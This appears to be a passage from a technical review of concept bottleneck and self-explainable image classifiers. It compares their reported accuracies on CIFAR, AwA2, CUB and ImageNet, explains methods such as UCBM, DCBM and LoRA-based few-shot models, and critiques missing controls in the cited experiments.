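If the scores for stripes and hooves are uncorrelated, have equal variance and stay the same in the altered copies, the same is true of their sum and difference, each divided by √2, so the Barlow Twins loss is zero for either pair. The loss that compares images with the same action is also the same for both pairs, because it depends only on the products cᵀc′, where c and c′ are the concept scores of two images. Neither loss can therefore distinguish "stripes" from "stripes plus hooves". BotCL's quantisation loss can, because a mixture of two yes-or-no concepts usually takes values other than 0 and 1, but that loss reduced BotCL's accuracy.

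Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, wanted concepts to keep their meaning when image style changes, for example from photographs to drawings. They made several strongly altered copies of each image and trained the concept encoder to give these copies concept vectors that were similar to each other and different from those of other images' copies. They also kept an average concept vector for each class, computed across both styles, and trained the encoder to bring each image's vector closer to its class average. A separate network that receives only the concepts helps select those that matter for the prediction.

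They trained the model on many images in one style and a few in another, then tested it on the second style. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, adding the contrastive loss to the class averages raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of styles, by 1.6 points on average. Comparisons with the other models are less reliable, because the paper's table lists the same accuracy, to a tenth of a point, for an ordinary network and one of the self-explainable models in all twelve cases. That is very unlikely for models trained separately.

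The contrastive loss barely improved consistency, which Sinha and colleagues measured as the overlap between the sets of concepts found in two images of the same class. On MNIST, the class averages raised this overlap from 0.86 to 0.94, and adding the contrastive loss left it at 0.94. Concepts that only restate the class also score high on this measure, because they are the same for every image in the class, and the model had as many concepts as classes. But some of the concepts they display are more general, such as one that covered round faces, including those of alarm clocks and rotary telephones.

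Training on altered copies of an image discourages concepts that depend on whatever was altered. If the copies differ in colour, for example, "yellow head" becomes hard to learn. Ignoring colour is useful for recognising a chair in a drawing but harmful for telling bird species apart. The designer has to decide in advance which differences between images are irrelevant, and that decision can shape the concepts as much as a list of labels would.

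### From pretext tasks to pretrained networks

Since 2025, much of this research has used self-supervision to train the backbone rather than the concept layer. *DINO-QPM* (2026), for example, builds an interpretable classifier on DINO, a large network that learned its features from images without labels. A separate step then analyses these features to find the concepts. Of the five unsupervised models in *CBM-Bench* (2026), some use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list, and one clusters image segments.

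This avoids having to predict an image's rotation from a handful of concepts, but the concept lists are far too long to read through. Three models in *CBM-Bench* have 4,741, 6,144 and 8,192 concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) therefore uses an existing classifier to select a small subset of such a list. It matched or exceeded that classifier's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods use.

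Slot attention also remains in use. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) applies it to text, together with a consistency loss. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (2026) uses it to find objects in images. It reports that the designer still has to set the maximum number of objects by hand, and that the compressed representation loses fine detail, which matters for highly textured images.

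*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the closest successor to the earlier experiments, changes the form of the concepts by expressing them in words. It uses self-supervision to train a vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, to propose these concepts. The model writes several descriptions of each unlabelled image, and CLIP measures how well each description fits that image compared with the other images in the batch. In a batch of four, "an animal outdoors" might fit every image equally well, which gives it a share of 0.25 and a score of ln 0.25 = −1.39. "A striped animal" might have a share of 0.9 for a zebra image and a score of −0.11. Training makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the second, and the cycle runs ten times.

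The researchers then collect the concepts into a fixed list, use CLIP to score each image on every concept, and train a linear classifier on the scores. Only this last step uses class labels. On CUB, accuracy rose from 74.77% with the untrained model's concepts to 85.11% with the trained model's, although its training images came from a different collection of wildlife photographs. Across eight datasets, including galaxies and medical scans, the method beat the best of four earlier concept-based methods by 7.37 points on average.

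Xiang and colleagues leave the source image unaltered because they do not want to decide beforehand which visual differences a concept should ignore. This also worked best in their tests. Accuracy levelled off at a lower value when they dropped the comparison with other images and rewarded only a good fit to the source image.

Each concept now has a name from the start, so nobody has to guess it from its highest-scoring images. But the name comes from one network and the score from another, and CLIP may give "striped animal" a high score because it recognises a zebra. In one application, the names were still accurate enough to be useful. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches appear mainly beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat them as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The discovered concepts included these patches, and 95.5% of the training images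 that the method flagged contained one. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier, the error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

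## Benchmark comparisons: accuracy with the full training set

Published accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the classifiers described so far range from about 70% to 94%. Much of this spread comes from the backbone, so a ranking by accuracy would largely reflect which backbone each model uses. The table includes results from 2021 and 2022 for historical context, while those from 2025 and 2026 show current performance. Where a row lists two concept counts, they apply to its two datasets from left to right. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparison.

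| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AwA2 | Backbone | Pretraining | Concepts | Concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN with a VAE, 2021 | 85.45% | 52.8% | 25.89% | ResNet-18 | not stated | – | none |
| SENN, 2022 | 84.50% | – | 76.41% | ResNet-18 | not stated | – | none |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2022 | 91.68% | – | 81.04% | ResNet-18 | not stated | 10 on CIFAR-10 | none |
| CBM, 2022 | – | – | 81.61% | ResNet-18 | not stated | 85 | human |
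| Sarkar and colleagues, 2022, with labels | – | – | 85.70% | ResNet-18 | not stated | 85 | human |
| SENN, 2025 | 75.60% | 43.46% | – | ResNet-18 | yes | 15, 20 | none |
| LCBM, 2025 | 81.33% | 57.92% | – | ResNet-18, frozen | yes | 15, 20 | none |
| SENN, 2025 | 91.97% | 74.23% | – | ViT-B/32 | yes | 15, 20 | none |
| LCBM, 2025 | 94.06% | 78.66% | – | ViT-B/32, frozen | yes | 15, 20 | none |
| One linear expert, 2026 | 81.5% | – | 97.6% | unclear on CIFAR-10; DINOv2 on AwA2 | yes | 143, 85 | automatic, human |
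| Two linear experts, 2026 | 85.5% | – | 97.6% | as above | yes | 143, 85 | automatic, human |
| Latent Class CBM, 2026 | 71.47% | 40.03% | – | two-layer network | no | 143, 892 | CLIP |

Sarkar and colleagues reported the results from 2021 and 2022. De Santis and colleagues, who developed LCBM, reported the 2025 results. The results for linear experts come from the 2026 work on mixtures of experts by De Santis and colleagues. With one expert, the mixture-of-experts model is an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a linear decision layer.

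### Why the rows cannot be ranked

SENN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.50% in the 2022 comparison. In the 2025 comparison, it is 75.60% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 91.97% with ViT-B/32, a transformer. On CIFAR-100, SENN with ViT-B/32 is 16 points more accurate than LCBM with ResNet-18, but LCBM is more accurate whenever the two use the same backbone.

Latent Class CBM has the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy in the table for a similar reason. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* trains a small two-layer convolutional network from scratch, without pretrained features. With this network, a standard bottleneck model with yes-or-no concepts reached 68.82% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.5% for the single linear expert on pretrained features. Both used 143 concepts. Latent Class CBM improved on the standard model by 2.65 points under equal conditions, but the table does not show this gain. On CIFAR-100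 it gained 2.0 points, but a model that represents each concept by an embedding did better, with 42.36%.

Results for older methods also depend on how well the researchers tuned them. When De Santis and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ViT-B/32, nearly all the models they tested on CIFAR-10 improved. The exception was BotCL trained with reconstruction, which fell from 67.32% to 30.15%. Better features should not lower accuracy, so training probably failed, and the figure is weak evidence of what BotCL can achieve.

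The size of the "full" training set varies slightly between experiments. Those from 2025 and 2026 set aside a tenth of the CIFAR training images for validation, leaving 45,000 for training.

### From 26% to 76% on AwA2

The largest discrepancy in the table is between two results from the same group. Sarkar and colleagues reported 25.89% on AwA2 for SENN with a VAE in 2021, and 76.41% for SENN a year later. The two models differ in their autoencoder, but that can hardly explain a gap of 50 points, since the 2021 model was slightly more accurate than the 2022 one on CIFAR-10.

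Pretraining could explain why only AwA2 changed so much. A ResNet-18 with random initial weights would have to learn to recognise 50 animals from a few hundred photographs each, whereas one pretrained on ImageNet can already distinguish many of them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so pretraining matters less there. This is a guess, because neither paper explains the discrepancy or states how the weights were initialised or the AwA2 images divided.

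A classifier tested only on animals it wasn't trained on would get every image wrong, so the official zero-shot split is an unlikely explanation.

Another result suggests that the 2021 model had learned AwA2 badly. In the test that switched off groups of concepts, accuracy "without concepts" was still 13.03% on AwA2, half that of the full model, but it fell to 1.61% on CIFAR-100. The 2021 AwA2 figures are therefore a poor baseline for later methods.

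### The accuracy of the backbone and of the concepts

The 2022 model's main accuracy figures, 91.68% and 81.04%, come from its ordinary last layer rather than its concepts. SENN and CBM have no such layer, so the fair comparison is with the 2022 model's concept-based predictions.

| | Rival model | 2022 model, backbone | 2022 model, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no concept labels | SENN, 84.50% | 91.68% | 90.86% |
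| AwA2, no concept labels | SENN, 76.41% | 81.04% | 79.29% |
| AwA2, with concept labels | CBM, 81.61% | 85.70% | 83.30% |

The 2022 model still leads in each case, but on AwA2 its lead over SENN shrinks from 4.6 to 2.9 points and its lead over CBM from 4.1 to 1.7.

The attribute labels raised the backbone's own accuracy on AwA2 by 4.7 points, even though its prediction does not use the concepts. The labels show which animals resemble one another, which may help the backbone learn better features, though they add no information about individual photographs. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger DenseNet-121 had a smaller effect, raising the headline accuracy to 92.85% on CIFAR-10 and 86.73% on AwA2 with labels.

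### LCBM compared with an ordinary classifier

Comparing models within one set of experiments avoids most of these problems. De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with an ordinary classifier that used the same backbone. They enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 by 224 pixels and averaged each result over three training runs.

| | Ordinary classifier | LCBM | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.50% | 81.33% | 0.17 |
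| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/32 | 94.62% | 94.06% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.51% | 57.92% | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 80.34% | 78.66% | 1.68 |

The gap of 0.17 points equals 17 of the 10,000 test images, about as much as accuracy varied between training runs. The gaps on CIFAR-100, where the model has to distinguish 100 classes using 20 concepts, are larger than this variation.

The ordinary ResNet-18 classifier is a weak reference. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.50%, ten points below that of the 2022 model's ResNet-18 backbone. De Santis and colleagues describe the reference as trained end to end, but the low figure suggests that its backbone was frozen, like LCBM's, or that its training was far from optimal. LCBM cannot adapt its features to CIFAR-10 because its backbone is frozen. It is only slightly less accurate than this reference, but the gap does not include the accuracy lost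 by freezing the backbone.

All the models compared with LCBM used the same number of concepts as it did, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, SENN reached 43.46% accuracy, and the label-free CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model and their scores from CLIP, reached 38.76%. LCBM scored at least 14 points higher, but this does not show that it learned better concepts, because the other two models represent each concept with a single number, while LCBM also gives each active concept an embedding of 128 numbers.

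### The cost of the bottleneck and the cost of linearity

A concept bottleneck model can lose accuracy because its concepts omit information or because its last layer is too simple. In 2026, De Santis and colleagues tested the same kinds of concepts with a linear layer and with a small neural network as the last step, which makes it possible to separate the two causes. To limit leakage, they trained the last step on the true concept labels and rounded yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1.

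| | Ordinary classifier | Concepts, then neural network | Concepts, then linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 87.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 81.7% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 97.6% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

On CIFAR-10, passing the prediction through the concepts lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, and making the last layer linear lowered it by another 0.3. Even on CUB, the linear layer accounted for only 1.8 of the 13.1 points lost. Most of the loss occurs before the last layer, so making that layer more complex would recover little accuracy.

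The test with nine attributes shows why. The researchers kept only "black", "gray", "stripes", "hairless", "flippers", "paws", "plains", "fierce" and "solitary". If two animals have the same nine values, no last layer, linear or not, can tell them apart using correct concept values.

A second linear expert raised accuracy in this test from 74.2% to 97.3%. The network that chooses between the two experts takes the whole image as input, so its choice acts as an unnamed tenth concept. With all 85 attributes, the second expert did not improve accuracy.

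On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose as the decision rule became more flexible. It was 81.5% with one fixed rule, 85.5% with two, and 87.3% with a model that computes its weights for each image, nearly matching the ordinary classifier's 87.6%. On CUB, computing weights for each image helped much less, and accuracy reached 70.4%.

The absolute CIFAR-10 accuracies are hard to compare with other results because one of the paper's appendices lists ResNet-18 as the backbone for low-resolution images, while another lists ViT-B/32 for CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier on ViT-B/32 reached 94.62% in the LCBM experiments, so 87.6% would be low for that backbone. The models can still be compared with each other if they all used the same features.

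### Extracting concepts from a finished network

SENN and LCBM learn their concepts while they learn to classify. The Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Model (UCBM) instead extracts concepts from an ordinary network that has already been trained. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, pass the training images through the network and collect the features in a table A, with one row per image. They then find two tables whose product approximates it:

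A ≈ UCᵀ

Each column of C is a concept, represented as a direction in the feature space, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one image. An invertible matrix could mix the concepts without changing the product, so the method needs a further constraint. K-means assigns each image to exactly one concept, principal component analysis puts the concepts at right angles to one another, and sparse autoencoders limit how many are active at once. UCBM uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative entries in U or C, so it can reconstruct an image's features only by adding concepts.

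The classifier then works as follows:

1. For each concept, it computes the normalised cosine similarity s between the image's features and the concept's direction.
2. A gate subtracts a learned offset o and replaces negative results with zero, so the concept score is π = max(0, s − o).
3. A linear layer with fixed weights W and biases b turns the concept scores into class scores.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.7 to "stripes" and 0.3 to "water", and both offsets are 0.4. The score for stripes is 0.3, and with a zebra weight of 2.0 it contributes 0.6 to the zebra score. The score for water is 0, so it contributes nothing to any class.

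Training leaves the backbone and the concept directions unchanged. It adjusts the offsets, weights and biases to minimise

Σ [L(Wπ(x) + b, y) + λ_π R(π(x))] + λ_w R(W)

where L is the classification error and the sum runs over the training images. R is the elastic net penalty, a mixture of a penalty on absolute values and one on overall size. Schrodi and colleagues give the absolute values a share of 0.99, which encourages many entries to become exactly zero. One penalty limits how many weights the layer uses, and the other limits how many concepts are active in an image. They also switch off concepts at random during training, because the sparse layer otherwise tended to rely too much on a single one.

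The gate depends on the image only through the concept's own similarity, so two images with the same similarities always get the same class scores. SENN does not guarantee this.

Schrodi and colleagues tested UCBM on ImageNet, CUB and Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes.

| | ImageNet | CUB | Places-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.69% |
| UCBM without gate or random switching | 79.60% | 74.64% | 51.90% |
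| UCBM | 79.03% | 74.58% | 50.86% |
| Concepts available | 3,000 | 200 | 1,825 |
| Average number active per image | 21.0 | 80.8 | 51.4 |

UCBM is 1.9 to 2.8 points less accurate than the original network. On ImageNet, only 0.6 points of the loss come from reducing the number of concepts in use from nearly 3,000 to 21.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

Models with more concepts tend to be more accurate. Schrodi and colleagues found this when they varied the number of concepts from half the number of classes to five times that number. De Santis and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and CIFAR-10. As the subsets grew, accuracy rose for models that add up the concepts' contributions but fell for models that combine concepts by strict logical rules, because one mistaken concept can make a whole rule fail.

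A reader may need to consider only some of a model's concepts, and researchers count these in at least two ways. Srivastava and colleagues count the non-zero weights per class. If each class has five, a reader can check the zebra score from five contributions. But comparing zebra with horse may involve ten concepts, and comparing it with all 1,000 ImageNet classes may involve thousands. Schrodi and colleagues therefore count the concepts that can affect any class score for a given image. By this measure, the label-free CBM used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts on ImageNet and reached 78.09% accuracy, while UCBM used 21 concepts and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate.

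In the 2026 experiments, the single linear expert had on average 4,249 nonzero weights out of 4,250 on AwA2 and 1,429 out of 1,430 on CIFAR-10, so each CIFAR-10 class score is a sum of about 143 contributions. A variant that searched for shorter formulas made of additions, subtractions and multiplications used about 30 concepts per class on CIFAR-10 and 42 on AwA2. Its accuracy was 2.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, at 78.6%, and 0.6 points lower on AwA2, at 97.0%.

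Accuracy with many concepts is also weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because a theorem by Srivastava and colleagues shows that random concepts do as well once there are as many concepts as features. UCBM uses 3,000 concepts for ImageNet, where its ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and 1,825 for Places-365, where its ResNet-18 has 512. Random directions could therefore in principle replace the extracted concepts without any loss of accuracy. The theorem assumes dot products, while UCBM uses normalised cosines, but this difference is unlikely to change the conclusion.

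*Concept Flow Models* reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for random concepts. This is about the same as SENN's accuracy with ResNet-18 and higher than Latent Class CBM's, although the backbones may differ.

A stricter test would replace the extracted directions that feed UCBM's gate and linear layer with random ones, keeping the same number of active concepts per image. If accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply with 21 active concepts, the extracted directions would be contributing something that random ones lack. For LCBM, a fair test would also need to limit embedding size, since three active concepts can pass on 384 numbers.

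### The accuracy cost on pretrained features

On AwA2, an ordinary classifier with one hidden layer reached 97.6% on features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. A bottleneck model with a linear layer over the 85 attributes was just as accurate. But the attribute list nearly identifies the animal, and De Santis and colleagues found the same accuracy, to within 0.1 points, for four other designs. With such features and all the attributes available, AwA2 is too easy a test to distinguish between good models.

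Ordinary classifiers on ViT-B/32 reached 94.62% on CIFAR-10 and 80.34% on CIFAR-100. LCBM came within 0.6 and 1.7 points of these without concept labels, although its weights vary by image and its embeddings carry much of the information. The label-free CBM, which has fixed weights and a single number per concept, lost 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 with 15 concepts and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 with 20. A fixed linear rule over a short list of concepts therefore still loses a lot of accuracy when there are many classes. None of these comparisons used DINOv2 features on the CIFAR datasets, so the loss there could be different.

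## Data-reduction experiments: accuracy with few images or few labels

Reducing each image to a short list of concepts usually lowers accuracy somewhat when there are many training images, but it might help when there are few, because a classifier with fewer adjustable weights is less able to memorise chance patterns in a small training set.

### Counting the weights

An ordinary last layer on ResNet-18 has one weight for each pair of class and feature. ResNet-18 has 512 features and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the layer has 51,200 weights. A linear decision layer over 20 concepts has only 2,000.

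These counts give a rough estimate of error, d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. This is a standard statistical result, stated in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023). Error here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones. The result holds if n is large, no parameter is redundant and the model can represent the true probabilities.

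| Training images from CIFAR-100 | Error with 2,000 weights | Error with 51,200 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (all) | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.20 | 5.12 |

A classifier that gave all 100 classes the same probability would have an error of at most ln 100, or 4.61, so the formula no longer applies when it gives 5.12. That value still shows that 5,000 images are far too few to determine 51,200 weights without further constraints.

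This calculation takes the concept scores as given. In practice the network has to learn them, and that changes the count.

| Part of the classifier | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 51,200 |
| Linear layer over 20 given concepts | 2,000 |
| The same layer plus a linear concept encoder | 12,240 |
| Linear network that computes relevance weights for each image | 1,024,000 |
| ResNet-18 backbone | about 11 million |

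On a frozen backbone, a linear encoder needs 512 × 20 = 10,240 weights. The encoder and decision layer together have less than a quarter as many weights as the ordinary layer. If training also adjusts the backbone, the bottleneck saves about 39,000 of more than 11 million weights, which is negligible.

The argument reverses for SENN, because its relevance network must produce 20 × 100 = 2,000 weights for each image. Even a single linear layer from the 512 features to these weights would have about a million parameters, 20 times as many as the ordinary last layer.

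A narrow layer also limits accuracy in a way that more data cannot fix. If 20 concepts omit something that distinguishes two classes, the classifier will confuse those classes however many images it learns from. A bottleneck should therefore outperform classifiers without one when there are few images and fall behind them as the number of images grows.

An ordinary network with an unnamed middle layer of 20 units also has 12,240 weights, so the weight count does not depend on the concepts being meaningful. An experiment meant to show that concepts improve accuracy on small datasets should therefore include such a network for comparison.

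### What theory predicts when the encoder is learned

Hayashi and Sawada analysed the simplest case in which a network learns both the encoder and the decision layer. A matrix B turns N input features into K concepts, and a matrix A turns the concepts into M outputs, so c = Bx and y = ABx. For large n the expected error is about λ/n, where λ takes the place of half the number of parameters. If every concept has labels,

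λ = (M + N)K/2

With 512 features, 20 concepts and 100 outputs, λ is 6,120. This is exactly half the number of entries in A and B.

For the same network without concept labels, λ is 5,920 if the outputs depend on all 20 middle units. This is 200 lower than with labels, which is half the number of entries in a 20 × 20 matrix. Such a matrix can mix the concepts without changing the class scores, so only concept labels determine its 400 entries. If the outputs depend on only ten independent combinations of the features, λ without labels falls to 3,460, because the spare units add little error.

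In a later paper the same researchers describe this as a loss of generalisation performance. However, the value of λ with concept labels measures error in predicting both the 20 concepts and the outputs, while the value without them measures error in predicting the outputs alone. A higher total therefore does not show that the bottleneck predicts classes worse.

The 2023 paper also includes a fairer comparison, with a multitask network that predicts the concepts alongside the outputs instead of using the concepts to predict the outputs. With 20 middle units, this network also has a λ of 6,120 in the example; with 30, its λ is 6,620. Putting the concepts in the middle of the network therefore makes no difference here, except that it fixes the width of the middle layer, which a designer might otherwise set too high.

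The theory covers linear networks and Bayesian prediction, which averages over all plausible weights, but image classifiers usually learn a single set of weights by gradient descent. Hayashi and Sawada point out that their results can still apply to the last layers on top of a frozen backbone. The results do not apply to SENN, whose relevance weights change with the image.

### Training on 10% to 100% of the images

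Sarkar and colleagues based their 2021 claim about training with little data on an experiment with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AwA2. They trained separate models on 10% to 100% of each dataset and tested them on unseen images. The baseline was SENN with a VAE, and the full method added the groups of concepts and the self-supervised tasks.

They also counted the epochs, or passes through the training images, that each model took to converge. They considered a model converged once its validation error had not improved, within a set tolerance, for ten epochs in a row.

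The paper reports that on both CIFAR datasets, the full method was consistently more accurate than the baseline, came close to its final accuracy with a smaller share of the images, and converged in fewer epochs. On AwA2, it also reached the desired accuracy sooner. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no table of values.

The AwA2 result is weak evidence. Both models reached only about 26% accuracy with all the images, so coming close to that with fewer images is not impressive. Ten percent of AwA2 is about 75 images per animal on average. Sarkar and colleagues describe training one model per fraction on this dataset, and a different random selection of images could give a noticeably different accuracy.

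Comparing training length in epochs favours the full method, which processes each training image along with two altered copies, and so handles three times as many images per epoch as ordinary training. For example, 20 epochs of the full method would involve as many images as 60 epochs of the baseline. The researchers chose epochs because running time is hard to measure reliably, but the number of images processed would have been a better substitute.

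The choice of baseline is a more serious limitation. The experiment covers only half of the combinations that a test of concepts would need.

| | No self-supervised tasks | Self-supervised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | not tested | not tested |
| Concepts and relevance weights | baseline | full method |

Sarkar and colleagues tested two models that both use concepts, so the difference in their results must come from the self-supervised tasks, the altered images or the division into groups. The comparison therefore does not test whether concepts help when data are scarce.

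Training a plain ResNet-18 on the same fractions of the data would show whether the concepts raise or lower accuracy. Adding the rotation and colour tasks to that network, still without concepts, would show how much the tasks contribute. If the tasks improved the plain network as much as they improved SENN, there would be no reason to credit the concepts for SENN's improvement.

It is also unknown whether the backbone was pretrained. If it was pretrained on ImageNet, the model given 10% of CIFAR-10 was trained on far more than 5,000 images in total.

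The retitled CVPR version of 2022 omits the experiment and makes no claim about low data.

### DCBM: finding concepts in 50 images per class

Later methods usually start from a large pretrained network and learn only the concepts and the decision layer from the new dataset. Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, designed a "data-efficient" concept bottleneck model of this kind. It finds its concepts in pieces of the training images:

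1. The program picks 50 random training images per class. For CUB, which has fewer images, it uses all of them.
2. A pretrained segmentation or detection network, such as Segment Anything, finds regions in each image. The program crops the image to a box around each region, so one photograph of a zebra might supply a head, a leg, a patch of grass and the whole animal.
3. CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen, turns each crop into a vector.
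4. K-means sorts these vectors into clusters, usually 2,048 of them. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
5. For a new image with CLIP vector f(x), the score of a concept with centre c is ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖², the dot product of the two vectors divided by the squared length of c.
6. A linear layer turns the concept scores into class scores. Its loss is the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which encourages sparsity.

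A user can look at the crops in a cluster to see what its concept stands for. The program can also name the concept by finding the common English word whose CLIP vector is closest to the cluster's centre. To remove an unwanted concept such as "stone", the user types the word, and the program deletes every centre that is similar enough to it.

Some versions also use human vocabulary earlier in the process. Grounding DINO, one of the detection networks, searches for things named in a text prompt. Prasse and colleagues prompted it with existing lists, such as the bird parts of CUB and the animal attributes of the AwA dataset.

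With 50 images per class, the model uses 96% fewer ImageNet images to generate concepts than comparable methods, and 99% fewer on Places365. Prasse and colleagues report that using even fewer images lowers accuracy slightly. *Data-Efficient Visual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the project, describes accuracy with 50 images per class as comparable to that of other methods and reports a 6% gap to a CLIP linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier trained directly on the pretrained features.

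These savings apply to the search for concepts. The experiment does not show that the decision layer can learn from 50 class-labelled images per class, so it is not a low-data test in the same sense as training on 10% of CIFAR-10.

The linear probe, which uses no concepts, is more accurate than the concept-based classifier, although both use CLIP's features. The high accuracy therefore comes from pretraining, and the concepts reduce it somewhat but provide an explanation. The segmentation networks also add knowledge from their own large training sets.

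The argument from the number of weights does not apply to this design either. For 100 classes, a layer over 2,048 concepts has 204,800 weights, four times as many as ResNet-18's ordinary last layer. The sparsity penalty limits how many of them the classifier uses, but a linear probe could be trained with the same penalty.

The concepts also outnumber the features, since the image vectors of the three CLIP versions in the study have between 512 and 1,024 entries. As with UCBM, random directions could therefore do equally well, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the crops supplied useful concepts.

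The experiment would be more informative if it trained the decision layer and the linear probe on the same small sets of labelled images, for example 1, 5, 10 and 50 per class. A control that replaces the cluster centres with random directions, keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, would also help. If the centres beat both the probe and the random directions when labels are scarce, the concepts themselves would explain some of the accuracy.

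### Learning a class from a handful of images

LaBo is a concept bottleneck model from 2023. According to Prasse and colleagues, it uses the language model GPT-3 to generate candidate concepts, then selects those that best distinguish the classes and overlap least.

GPT-3's class descriptions could help when there are few images, because GPT-3 can describe a zebra without any training images of zebras. A linear probe that starts from random weights lacks this information. If a model like LaBo beats the probe with one image per class, the advantage may come from the language model's knowledge of the classes rather than from the bottleneck. A fairer probe would start from the CLIP text vectors of the same descriptions, which would give it the same knowledge without the bottleneck.

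*Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with images alone. It uses a standard few-shot test, in which a model first trains on many labelled images of some classes and then has to recognise other classes from a few examples. In a "5-way 5-shot" task, the model learns five new classes from five labelled images each, or 25 images in total.

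The model compares each region of an image with a set of learned concept vectors and condenses the results into one score per concept. It averages the concept scores of each class's five examples to form a prototype for that class. The model assigns a new image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image's concept scores.

No training of a decision layer takes place for the new classes, yet the similarity is still a sum with one contribution per concept. Suppose the average zebra has scores of 0.9 for stripes, 0.2 for water and 0.7 for hooves, the average horse has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and a new image has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. Dividing each product of scores by the lengths of the two vectors gives these contributions:

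| | Contribution to zebra | Contribution to horse |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Water | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hooves | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| **Cosine similarity** | **1.00** | **0.69** |

The weights are averages of the examples, so they don't have to be fitted by gradient descent. This avoids much of the overfitting that a newly trained layer would risk with 25 images. However, if all scores are positive, a concept can never count against a class in the explanation, whereas a trained layer could give "water" a negative weight for "zebra".

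Ji and colleagues also limit how much training can change the backbone. They argue that adjusting all its weights with little data distorts the pretrained features and makes different concepts overlap. Their model instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two small matrices:

W = W₀ + αBA

Fully adjusting a 768 × 768 matrix would mean changing 589,824 numbers, while B and A together contain only 6,144 if they have rank 4. The model has several such pairs, called experts, and a gating network sets how much each one contributes to each part of the image. The gate also receives the concept module's output, so the adaptation can depend on which concepts are active.

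Two further parts combine features from several depths of the backbone and push the concept vectors towards being at right angles to one another.

The model beat earlier self-explainable models by 4.2% to 8.7% in the 5-way 5-shot test on six datasets, including CUB and CIFAR-FS. These are relative gains, so a gain of 4.2% on an accuracy of 80% would give 83.4%. Random guessing is right 20% of the time here and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100, so accuracies in this test can't be compared directly with those of a 100-class classifier.

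Having concepts cannot by itself explain the gain over other self-explainable models, because those models have them too. The gain may come from better use of the pretrained backbone through LoRA, from the combined features or from the way the model separates its concepts. To measure what concepts contribute, one could keep the same backbone, experts and training classes but compare ordinary feature vectors instead of concept scores. The test also relies on a large supply of labelled images for the training classes, so it does not represent a hospital with 25 scans and no related collection.

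### When concept labels are scarce

The knee X-ray model of Koh and colleagues matched a standard network's accuracy with a quarter of the images, but it used more labels in total. It used 11 labels per X-ray while the standard network used one, so it used 275 labels on 25 X-rays for every 100 labels the standard network used on 100 X-rays.

The gain probably comes from those additional labels. A comparison with a multitask network trained on the same gradings would show whether the bottleneck also contributes to the gain.

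Labeling only some of the concepts is one way to reduce the work. Hayashi and Sawada (2024) extend their theory to this case in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, where the network learns the remaining concepts without labels, as SENN does. They prove that the leading term of the expected error is never higher than when every concept is labeled.

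In the earlier example, suppose 10 of the 20 concepts have labels and the outputs depend on all 10 unlabelled concepts. The upper bound on λ is then 6,070, which is 50 lower than the 6,120 for full labelling. The difference is half of 10 × 10, because the 10 unlabelled concepts can mix freely with one another.

Hayashi and Sawada conclude that the partial model should outperform the fully labelled one, but note that the two models observe different numbers of concepts, so their errors are not quite comparable. The partial model does not have to predict human labels for ten concepts, and those ten may mean nothing to a person. The theorem supports labelling fewer concepts when the goal is to predict what is labelled, but it does not show that the resulting explanations are as good.

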